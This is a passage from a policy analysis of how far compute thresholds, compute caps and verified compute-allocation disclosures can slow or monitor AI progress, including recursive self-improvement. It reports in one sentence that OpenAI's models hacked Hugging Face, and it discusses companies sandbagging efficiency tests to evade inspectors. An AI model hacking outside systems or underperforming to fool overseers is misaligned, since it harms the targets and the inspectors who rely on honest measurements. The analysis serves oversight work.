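| 16× | Catching up, median | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60× | Catching up, weighted average | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A training run of 10²⁶ operations occupies about 100,000 chips like the H100 for 29 days, while a run of 10²⁴ operations occupies 1,000 for the same time. Anyone who wanted to reach today's capability in secret with the smaller run would have to hide only a hundredth as many chips. The money needed also falls as chips improve. The think tank CNAS estimated, based on the trends of a few years ago, that training a model of any given capability becomes about 1,000 times cheaper within five years.

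Above all, the table assumes that research continues. If a treaty shut down most research into training methods, g would fall towards 1 and a threshold would stay effective for far longer. It would still lose some effectiveness at first, because developers could adopt methods that others had already found. If AI systems doubled the speed of research, ln g would double and every period in the table would halve. Recursive self-improvement would therefore make a threshold lose effectiveness faster than past trends suggest.

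The example also applies one rate at every scale, although some methods help only in large runs. It uses benchmark scores to measure capability, but developers can train for the benchmarks, which would make catching up look faster than it is in practical work.

### Thresholds in current law

The European Union's AI Act imposes requirements on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A federal bill that Anthropic drafted, and that was circulating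 in Congress in October 2026, would set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that he also argues that training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do.

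Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong). California's definition also counts those stages. Under SB 53 as enacted, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were therefore not frontier models. Anthropic would still be covered if it had trained at least one model above California's threshold, because the law also applies to developers. But SB 53 requires a report with each new frontier model, and Anthropic would not have to produce one for models below the threshold. The EU's threshold would still cover any of those models that used more than 10²⁵ operations.

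Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. If outsiders have also overestimated the compute used to train other recent models, they have probably underestimated how fast efficiency is improving, because those models reached their level of performance with less compute than outsiders thought.

The disclosure started an argument about agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN called it really bad news for most of them and gave the example of Plan A, a proposal to publish algorithmic advances openly on the theory that every cluster big enough to exploit them would be monitored. If leading models need less compute than the planners thought, an unmonitored cluster could become dangerous sooner. Another user concluded that covert projects would be easier than the planners assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

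Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on training costs, replied that Kaplan's statement is about most of the models, so the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods found since then reduce the compute needed by about a factor of 3. Matching it would still take about 10²⁶. These are an outsider's guesses, and outsiders' estimates were recently shown to be too high. But Nesov identifies what matters for a cap, which is how much compute the first dangerous capability requires. If that were 3 × 10²⁶ today, an efficiency gain of 6× a year would bring it down to 10²⁴ in a little over three years.

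### Can a threshold serve as a first filter?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends thresholds as a way to detect models that might be risky and deserve a closer look, without equating compute with danger. A developer whose model exceeds a threshold might have to notify the regulator and submit to evaluations and risk assessments, which would determine what precautions apply. Under its proposal, regulators would also update the thresholds and combine them with other metrics, so an outdated threshold could be corrected without abandoning the approach.

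Compute does have an advantage as a filter, because a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how many operations it will take, while a model can't be evaluated until it exists. The filter can also be crude as long as it errs towards including too many models, since the evaluations that follow will clear the harmless ones.

Legal compute thresholds can be changed. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold without new legislation and can designate models below it. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology is to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but these take effect only if the legislature acts. Companies may accept stricter rules after an incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it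 after OpenAI's own models hacked Hugging Face.

A compute threshold would have to fall quickly to keep tracking the same capability. If algorithmic efficiency improved 6× a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two and 4.6 × 10²³ after three, which is less than half the size at which MIRI's treaty would ban a run outright. A regulator also wouldn't know how fast to lower the threshold. After one year, the right level could be 3.3 × 10²⁵ if efficiency improves 3× a year, or 1.7 × 10²⁴ if it improves 60×.

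The number of models above any fixed compute threshold keeps growing, which creates pressure to raise the threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from similar projections that a regulator would have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. Lowering the threshold as algorithms become more efficient would cover many more models. Raising it keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but exempts models that would have counted as frontier models a year or two before.

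David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in October that the 10²⁵-operation threshold in Anthropic's bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison considerably, because a threshold near 10²⁷ would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Sacks's concern about the cost to small developers still holds, because more of them will cross 10²⁵ as computing gets cheaper.

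A law could exempt small developers by adding a test of company size. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the design choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. A size test makes sense if only rich companies can build dangerous models, but it would miss a small developer with unusually efficient methods.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency seriously weaken training-compute limits as a way to monitor recursive self-improvement. Of two developers with equally capable models, the one with better methods uses less compute and is more likely to stay under the limit. If AI research agents start finding improvements quickly, the company that has them will need less and less compute to train a given model, and the limit will become least reliable for the company that most needs attention.

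For now, this is less of a problem with the leading companies than with their followers. A company with better methods usually still wants the strongest model it can get, so it uses the compute it saves for a larger effective run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. As long as each leading company trains at least one very large model, a threshold identifies the companies that an evaluator should visit, even if it is a poor guide to which of their models matter. A threshold is much weaker as a cap on capability, and lowering it on a schedule would help only if somebody could measure how fast efficiency was rising.

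### Could a verifier measure efficiency directly?

No one has published a worked-out proposal for verifying algorithmic efficiency between parties who distrust each other. Voluntary disclosures also mostly omit it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes public measures of how much of a company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute, but not of algorithmic efficiency. The components of a verification method do exist, though, and it is possible to see roughly how they would fit together and where they would fail.

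Inspectors could supervise reference runs, in which a company trains a model every six months with the same amount of compute and its best current methods. A hidden set of tests would measure the result. Because F stays the same in Ho and colleagues' equation, any rise in C comes from b. With their k of 0.168, a 0.15-point rise in C between two runs would mean efficiency had grown by a factor of exp(0.15/0.168), or about 2.4, in half a year, which is close to 6× a year.

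The chip-hours for such a run, at 10²² operations, would cost only around $21,000 at the price implied by nanochat's training bill. The trusted data centre that verification researchers want for re-running declared work could host the test and release only the score, so inspectors would never see the training recipe.

If regulators lowered the threshold whenever efficiency rose, companies would have an incentive to score badly on the reference run. A company could leave out its best method, so its score would be only a lower bound on its efficiency. Small runs would also miss methods that help only at large scale. And a company could train on data generated by a larger model, so inspectors would have to count the compute used to produce the data as well as the compute used in the run.

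Measuring real models would get around some of the sandbagging. A verifier who knows how much compute went into a model the company actually uses, and has tested how capable that model is, can calculate the company's efficiency. If an older model took 10²⁶ operations and a newer one earns the same score with 10²⁵, the company has become ten times more efficient, whatever it says about its methods. To hide the gain, it would have to hide the model's ability in the tests or keep the model itself secret. The verifier would still have to confirm the compute using the re-running and compute accounting that chip-focused researchers are developing, so measuring efficiency can add to hardware monitoring but can't replace it.

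**Records of compute multipliers.** Companies already measure many of their improvements individually. In a 2025 essay quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers, many around 1.2×, some around 2×, and a few around 10×. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suspects that companies measure their overall algorithmic progress every few months, and wants them to publish the data. An auditor with access to these records could see whether companies were finding multipliers faster, perhaps before outsiders could see the change in a new model.

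The records would need common definitions, because multipliers from different teams can't always be multiplied together. Amodei guessed in the same essay that the total gain was about 4× a year. The sceptical post points out that this would compound to about 16,000× over seven years, and suggests that some gains may have been counted twice. In its example, a company gets 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and the added complexity lowers the figure to 40 per cent. Its engineers bring it back to 60 per cent. They might record a multiplier of 1.5×, but the company is getting no more out of each chip than when it started. An auditor who multiplied that 1.5× by the growth in chips would count part of the growth twice. The records would also have to state the size of the run used to measure each multiplier.

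**Public speedruns.** In the nanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model in the least time. Anyone can read and rerun the winning code, so a regulator wouldn't have to take the results on trust. A regulator could use a series of public records to see how quickly openly known methods were improving, and therefore how much compute a covert developer could save without doing any research. That saving would be a useful minimum for deciding how far to reduce a threshold.

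Speedruns provide no information about methods that companies keep secret, and results from small models do not reliably predict results for large ones. Training time is also only a rough measure of the number of operations. In 2024 contestants gained 9 per cent just by switching to a newer version of PyTorch, a standard software library. Regulators would need a contest that counts operations and holds the training data constant, or separate contests for algorithms and data.

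Secrecy limits all of this more than technology does. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually broad access to Anthropic when it examined how much AI was speeding up research there. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but readers can't check the reasoning. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even METR's access did not settle the question.

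An evaluator that both a company and its own government trust can work under those conditions. Rival governments would find it much harder, because Chinese inspectors who read an American company's list of multipliers could take the methods home, and American inspectors in China could do the same. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is even stronger here, since a leaked method would lower the compute that everyone needs and make the threshold obsolete sooner. A sealed facility that released only a score would prevent the leak, but the inspectors would have to accept the score without seeing whether the company had used its best methods.

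## How much compute AI research needs

Better algorithms weaken a limit on compute, but researchers need compute to find better algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that with more compute, researchers can run more experiments to validate their ideas. A government that restricts chips might therefore slow algorithmic progress without inspecting any algorithms. This is the best reply hardware-focused researchers have to the critique.

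Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a public product. Other researchers have estimated similar ratios for Chinese companies. A threshold on the size of a single run would barely restrict the compute used outside final runs, but a cap on research compute would reduce it. How much a cap would slow research depends on how large the experiments have to be and on whether more or better researchers can make up for having fewer chips.

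### What past innovations cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute was used in the experiments behind 36 pretraining innovations. Barnett works at MIRI, whose draft treaty would restrict research as well as chips. The study starts from two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, because their developers described the training in detail. Barnett listed the innovations that went into these models and their predecessors, found the paper that introduced each one, and added up the operations used to train every model in that paper. Where possible, Barnett also recorded the computing power of the hardware.

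The original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which are far weaker than the H100. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory over many chips, took almost no operations, but its developers tested it on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Some of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so checking that the result was still correct didn't require training a whole model.

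If regulators had capped every research group at the equivalent of eight H100s, about half of the innovations would still have been possible. A cap on total operations, set at the number used to train GPT-2, would also have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

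Experiments this small are also very hard to find. Scher puts the halfway point at around 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could perform in under four days at the speed assumed earlier. MIRI's treaty would start to monitor training runs only at ten times that size. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight such chips in the world.

Barnett's figures probably understate the compute that research needs. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and most of the later work that confirmed it in larger models. They also leave out innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret, and everything that happens after pretraining. On the other hand, the researchers behind these innovations mostly had plenty of chips. Under a cap, they could have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones sooner, or run their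 hardware for longer.

The experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that took a meaningful number of operations, operations grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and the hardware capacity used grew by a factor of 2.1. Computing per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so lower prices explain only part of the growth. If the trends continue to 2028, the medians will be 10²⁴ operations and around 1,000 H100s per innovation. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, even though they would be 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

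A cluster of 1,000 H100s could also complete a run forbidden under MIRI's treaty in 29 days, so a verifier able to find a cluster used for such a run could find a research cluster of the same size. But the research cluster might divide its 10²⁴ operations among hundreds of experiments, each far below the treaty's limit. The verifier would have to limit the chips available for research as well as the size of each run.

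### Gains that grow with scale

Barnett's catalogue counts every innovation once, whether it saved 5 per cent of the compute or 95 per cent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the main innovations improved efficiency, to explain an earlier estimate that pretraining efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

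Gundlach and colleagues first took a small Transformer and removed modern improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of the tested changes together, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by 7.9×. This is less than the 21.7× obtained by multiplying the separate results, because the improvements partly overlap. Even with allowances for better data and other changes they did not test, they could explain a gain of less than 100× for small models.

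Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9× for an easy performance target to 29× for a harder one. They extrapolate that the advantage reaches 352× at 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as a typical amount of compute for 2023. A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data gave a further 3.7× gain at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain they could reconstruct. They argue that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress if most of it depends on scale in this way.

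In the equation from Ho and colleagues in the previous section, C = k ln F + b, an innovation's benefit depends on scale if it raises k, because a higher k adds more capability to models trained with more compute. An innovation that raises b adds the same amount to every model. If k rose from 0.168 to 0.200, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would gain about 0.29 points more than one trained with 10²², roughly as much as a year of better algorithms and data has added at the frontier. Ho and colleagues assumed in their main estimates that only b changes, but they note that changes in k matter for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

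The extrapolation is long, because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than today's leading models. The 352× figure is also sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with size. Few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. In the paper's sensitivity tests, though, the two large changes still explained most of the gain when the difference in scaling was 25 per cent larger or smaller.

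*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the paper behind the 22,000-fold estimate, had reached the opposite conclusion. It fitted equations to published results from many models and found that changes in how performance scales had contributed negligibly. Gundlach and colleagues have the advantage of controlled experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the Gundlach paper's case against purely scale-free progress conclusive. Neither the 2024 paper nor the Gundlach paper covers the reinforcement learning and reasoning methods behind much of the progress since 2023.

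The findings of Barnett and Gundlach conflict less than they seem to. The Transformer, the most valuable innovation in one study, is among those that needed little compute to develop in the other. Eight H100s would have been more than enough to invent it, but not enough to get its full benefit. A tight cap on compute might therefore reduce the value of each innovation more than the number of innovations.

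A cap could still prevent some discoveries. Scher cites industry reports that many ideas that work in small experiments do poorly in large ones, so researchers need large experiments to tell which are worth keeping. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods may make small models worse and large models better. A group with few chips would probably discard such methods.

None of this makes a loose cap much more effective. The ban in MIRI's treaty starts at about 77 times the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, so every gain they counted would still be possible under that cap.

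### Would researchers adapt to a cap?

Cunningham and colleagues use two extreme equations to show what might happen if training compute stopped growing. A is again algorithmic efficiency, and T is training compute. If progress does not depend on scale, capability is simply effective compute,

$$C = A \times T$$

and it keeps rising for as long as A rises. If progress depends on scale completely, capability is

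$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose T stays at 10. Improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100 in both cases. Improving A from 10 to 1,000 raises capability to 10,000 in the first case but leaves it at 100 in the second, because the developer lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. In the second case, AI researchers could keep improving the algorithms without producing a more capable model.

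But the historical pattern may have a different cause. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale and little reason to look for ones that make the most of a fixed budget. Under a cap, these incentives would reverse. Barnett similarly predicts that scarcity could push researchers towards innovations that need less compute both to develop and to use. Past data can't show how much they would find, because no leading company has had to work under such a cap.

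### A formula for the speed of research

Economists describe the relationship between inputs and output with a production function. For AI research, the inputs are labour and compute for experiments, and the output is the speed of algorithmic progress. Ryan Greenblatt uses a simple version in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by an AI safety non-profit:

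$$\text{speed of progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times E^{0.45}$$

E is the compute available for experiments. L is the labour uplift, meaning how many times faster a company's staff would have to work without AI to be as useful as they are with it. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed of progress.

If AI makes researchers ten times faster and the number of chips stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. Researchers who think of experiments faster than their chips can run them lose much of the benefit of working faster.

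Now suppose a rule makes a company cut its experiments from 66 per cent of a fixed stock of chips to 20 per cent, with the rest going to customers or safety work. Experimental compute falls to 0.30 of its former level, and the speed of progress falls to

$$0.30^{0.45} \approx 0.58$$

or 58 per cent of the former pace. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of overall AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. If the runs kept growing as before, overall progress would therefore fall to only about 72 per cent of its former pace.

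Labour can make up for the loss if

$$L^{0.55} = \frac{1}{0.58}$$

which gives an uplift of about 2.7×. A company that had to give up more than two thirds of its experimental compute would be back at its old pace once AI had made its researchers 2.7 times faster. A fixed cap therefore buys a period of slower research, which ends when AI assistance has improved enough. Regulators would have to keep tightening the cap to maintain the slower pace.

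The formula leaves out diminishing returns to research, so it describes the pace of research at a given moment, not over several years. Greenblatt trusts it for changes of less than about 30-fold, and considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, somewhat plausible. Uplift also has to be measured as an increase in speed, because ten times as many researchers would be much less useful than the same researchers working ten times as fast. A thousand extra copies of an AI agent therefore do not amount to an uplift of a thousand.

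### When labour can't replace chips

Greenblatt's formula assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that a company can always make up for missing chips with enough extra labour. If a question can only be settled by training a large model, even a brilliant researcher can't settle it without chips.

A more general formula allows for this. With labour and compute both set to 1 at today's levels, it is

$$\text{speed of progress} = \left(0.55\,L^{\rho} + 0.45\,E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

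The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Greenblatt's. Labour replaces compute more easily when σ is above 1, and the scarcer input increasingly limits progress as σ falls below 1. At σ = 0.5, even infinite labour could speed up research by a factor of only 1/0.45, or about 2.2, without more chips.

The table applies the same two changes under different assumptions.

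| Assumption | Speed after a 10× labour uplift | Speed after cutting experiments from 66% to 20% of chips | Labour uplift that cancels the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's main version (0.55 and 0.45) | 3.5× | 58% | 2.7× |
| Labour matters more (0.7 and 0.3) | 5.0× | 70% | 1.7× |
| Compute matters more (0.3 and 0.7) | 2.0× | 43% | 16× |
| Easy substitution (σ = 2) | 4.8× | 64% | 1.9× |
| Poor substitution (σ = 0.5) | 2.0× | 49% | No uplift is enough |

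The last column matters most for policy. If σ is below about 0.6, no amount of AI labour could return the company to its old speed, so a cap on research compute would keep working however good the AI researchers became. If σ is 1 or above, the cap would stop working once uplift reached some modest level.

Today's data can hardly distinguish these cases. At a labour uplift of 1.5×, Greenblatt's formula predicts that research speeds up by 25 per cent, and the version with σ = 0.5 predicts 22 per cent. No company measures its progress precisely enough to tell these apart. At an uplift of 100×, the predicted speedups would be 12.6× and 2.2×, but by then it would be late to find out which was right. Toner and colleagues had already doubted that evidence would reveal a bottleneck in advance.

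In all of these formulas, labour requires no chips, which is true of people but not of AI agents. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents did all the research, a rule that cut all research compute by 70 per cent would reduce the number of both agents and experiments. The pace of research could then fall to as little as 30 per cent of its previous rate, instead of 58 per cent. In this respect, automation would make a cap more powerful, although better models would steadily get more work out of each chip.

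### What the estimates show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to prices. They fitted two versions of the general formula to data from 2014 to 2024. If chips became half as expensive relative to researchers, a company with σ = 1 would double its chips per researcher. With σ = 2 it would quadruple them, and with σ = 0.5 it would increase them by only about 40 per cent, because extra chips would be of little use without more people.

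Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Besides the quality of the data, they point to uncertainty about whether researchers need larger experiments as the largest models grow. If they do, a company can have more chips every year and still be short of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The world's total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's research chips grew at that slower rate, the number of full-sized experiments it could run would fall by about a quarter each year.

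If small experiments are informative enough, compute is less of a bottleneck. As algorithmic efficiency improves, the same chips can run more tests. Better researchers may also learn more from each test and waste fewer of them. Scher cites studies that disagree about how severe the bottleneck is, including work by Whitfill and Wu and by Tom Davidson, and concludes that nobody has publicly established how much compute limits frontier research.

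The estimates also describe either human research or a world in which AI already matches human researchers. Whitfill explained in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the analysis is about what happens once an AI can perfectly substitute for AI researchers. AI could speed up research considerably before then, while it is still good at some tasks and poor at others.

AI's uneven abilities could create another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take more resources to test. By Amdahl's law, the steps that AI can't improve would limit the overall gain. Some of the innovations in Barnett's study that needed the least compute were easy to check. AI agents with few chips could quickly produce many like these and then run out of easy improvements.

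Cunningham and colleagues also calculated how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is that each additional point must make research at least 15 per cent more productive. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

$$1 \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

The 1 is the return to research, based on the growth of efficiency and research effort, both about threefold a year. The 6.5 reflects how strongly better algorithms raise the index, and ε is the gain in research productivity per index point. The inequality holds when ε exceeds about 0.15.

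Anthropic's models improved by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, the company's engineers reported a fourfold labour uplift, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. The shortfall is larger under Greenblatt's formula: if experimental compute had stayed fixed, a fourfold labour uplift would have sped up research by only 2.1×, or about 5 per cent a point.

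The threshold is sensitive to its assumptions, though. It uses the old estimate that efficiency improves threefold a year. If the true rate were tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort still grew threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent. The 9 per cent estimate would then exceed it, but the 5 per cent estimate would not. The answer would depend on how much researchers lose by waiting for chips, which nobody has measured. If research effort is growing faster than threefold, as OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests, the threshold rises again.

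In a July 2026 note on the first version of this work, METR (2026) called the calibration very loose. METR lists shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments as reasons an acceleration might not last. It does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and does not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". The reply to the critique therefore has a sound basis, since AI research clearly uses a lot of compute, but a chip shortage can't be relied on to stop recursive self-improvement.

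Companies could supply better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing the teams' progress. This would be expensive, but AI agents could replace some of the human labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Why a six-week delay may save only two or three days

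In November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay was mainly meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

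The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the delay would slow AI progress as a whole. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate depends on Anthropic having delayed a training run without stopping research and development.

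During the six weeks, researchers and their AI agents can keep looking for better methods. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, it improves by about 23 per cent in six weeks. The delayed run can use those improvements, so the resulting model should be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November. Anthropic could also use the chips reserved for the run to do experiments in the meantime. The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research, during which it has to rely on somewhat weaker agents.

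A rough calculation shows how this could amount to two or three days. If working with the older model slows research by 6 per cent, the company loses about two and a half days of progress over 42 days. This is an illustration, not the AI Futures Project's own method. The forecast can hold even if training runs are important, as long as one new model makes only a modest difference to the speed of research and the company can catch up on everything else.

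Restricting which models do the research has a larger effect in the same forecasts. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The wait applies to every model, so the delays add up, while the pretraining delay happens once. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They consider even a 60-day wait too weak, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

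These results come from one forecasting model and depend on its assumptions about how much each new AI speeds up research. Lifland also favours caps on research compute over some of Amodei's proposals. Still, readers can check the reason for the small effect against Greenblatt's formula: a pause in pretraining leaves E unchanged or raises it, and lowers L only slightly.

According to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. This transfer could matter more than the pause. If it cut capabilities research labour by a tenth, the formula gives a slowdown of up to 6 per cent, or about three weeks for every year the transfer lasted. An inspector who monitored only large training runs would have detected the pause, but not the transfer of staff or the experiments that continued on the remaining chips.

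## Verifying what compute is used for

To tell whether a company's AI research is slowing down, an inspector needs to know how the company divides its chips between research and everything else. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD) for this purpose. A company would log every job its chips run, publish the share of compute that goes to each purpose, and let an independent auditor check the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) combines these disclosures with a cap that would move compute away from making AI more capable and towards customers and safety work. Dean and Larsen (2026) give the details on a website of the same name. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they aren't very confident in any single detail.

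### From a log of jobs to a published figure

The log would hold the type of chip, the time window and the chip-hours used for every job. For an experiment, it would also include the owner, the code and datasets, the AI agent that started it, and any further jobs or agents it launched. For inference, it would include the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the output feeds into training. The company would also log the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to retain any text.

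The company then converts its chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, because some chips are faster than others. The conversion ratio can change the share of compute attributed to research. Suppose a company does research on 40,000 new chips and serves customers on 60,000 old ones. If it counts a new chip as two old ones, research takes 80,000 of 140,000 units, or 57 per cent. If it counts a new chip as three old ones, research takes 67 per cent, although every chip is doing the same job. The company could honestly use either ratio, since a chip may be twice as fast at one task and three times as fast at another. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their ratios.

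Next, people and AI classifiers sort the jobs by whether they contributed to capabilities. Larsen and Dean define capabilities compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and running AI agents that help with any of these. A cap on capabilities compute would therefore limit final training runs as well as experiments.

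The company also has to estimate how much of its compute is idle because chips are broken, held as spares or not yet in service. Larsen and Dean give two invented examples of these disclosures, one for a company working at full speed and one for a company that has moved compute out of capabilities work.

| Use of compute | Full speed | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
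| Customer usage that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer usage | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities take 66 per cent of compute in one case and 20 per cent in the other, including customer usage that feeds into training. At full speed, the idle share is larger than the share for research with little effect on capabilities, so a company could hide a sizeable programme by reporting busy chips as idle. Hardware researchers are developing power measurements that would be a fairly direct check on this.

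Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks. It would explain the method, list discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects the company had classified as non-capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10 per cent of that compute had gone to capabilities work, there would be about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) that at least one of the 30 descriptions covered such work. If 2 per cent had, the chance would be 45 per cent for one disclosure and 97 per cent over six disclosures. The sampling works only if the descriptions are honest and somebody reading them can recognise capabilities work.

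Dean and Larsen also want penalties for misreporting. Companies could start by including the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, and later move them into their financial reports. A chief executive who is liable for a false figure has a strong reason to check it internally. But executives could still lie, and staff could deceive them.

The public would see the percentages, but only the auditor would see the log. METR similarly saw evidence at Anthropic that it could not publish. A few percentages reveal little about a company's methods, so companies have less reason to withhold them than to withhold most of what METR saw. The project descriptions would be more sensitive.

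### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has already released some figures of this kind. In September 2026 it proposed compute allocation as one of three public measures of AI development. Its reason, quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), was that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and could therefore be a critical means of pacing AI development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, and AI-driven research and development about 12 per cent.

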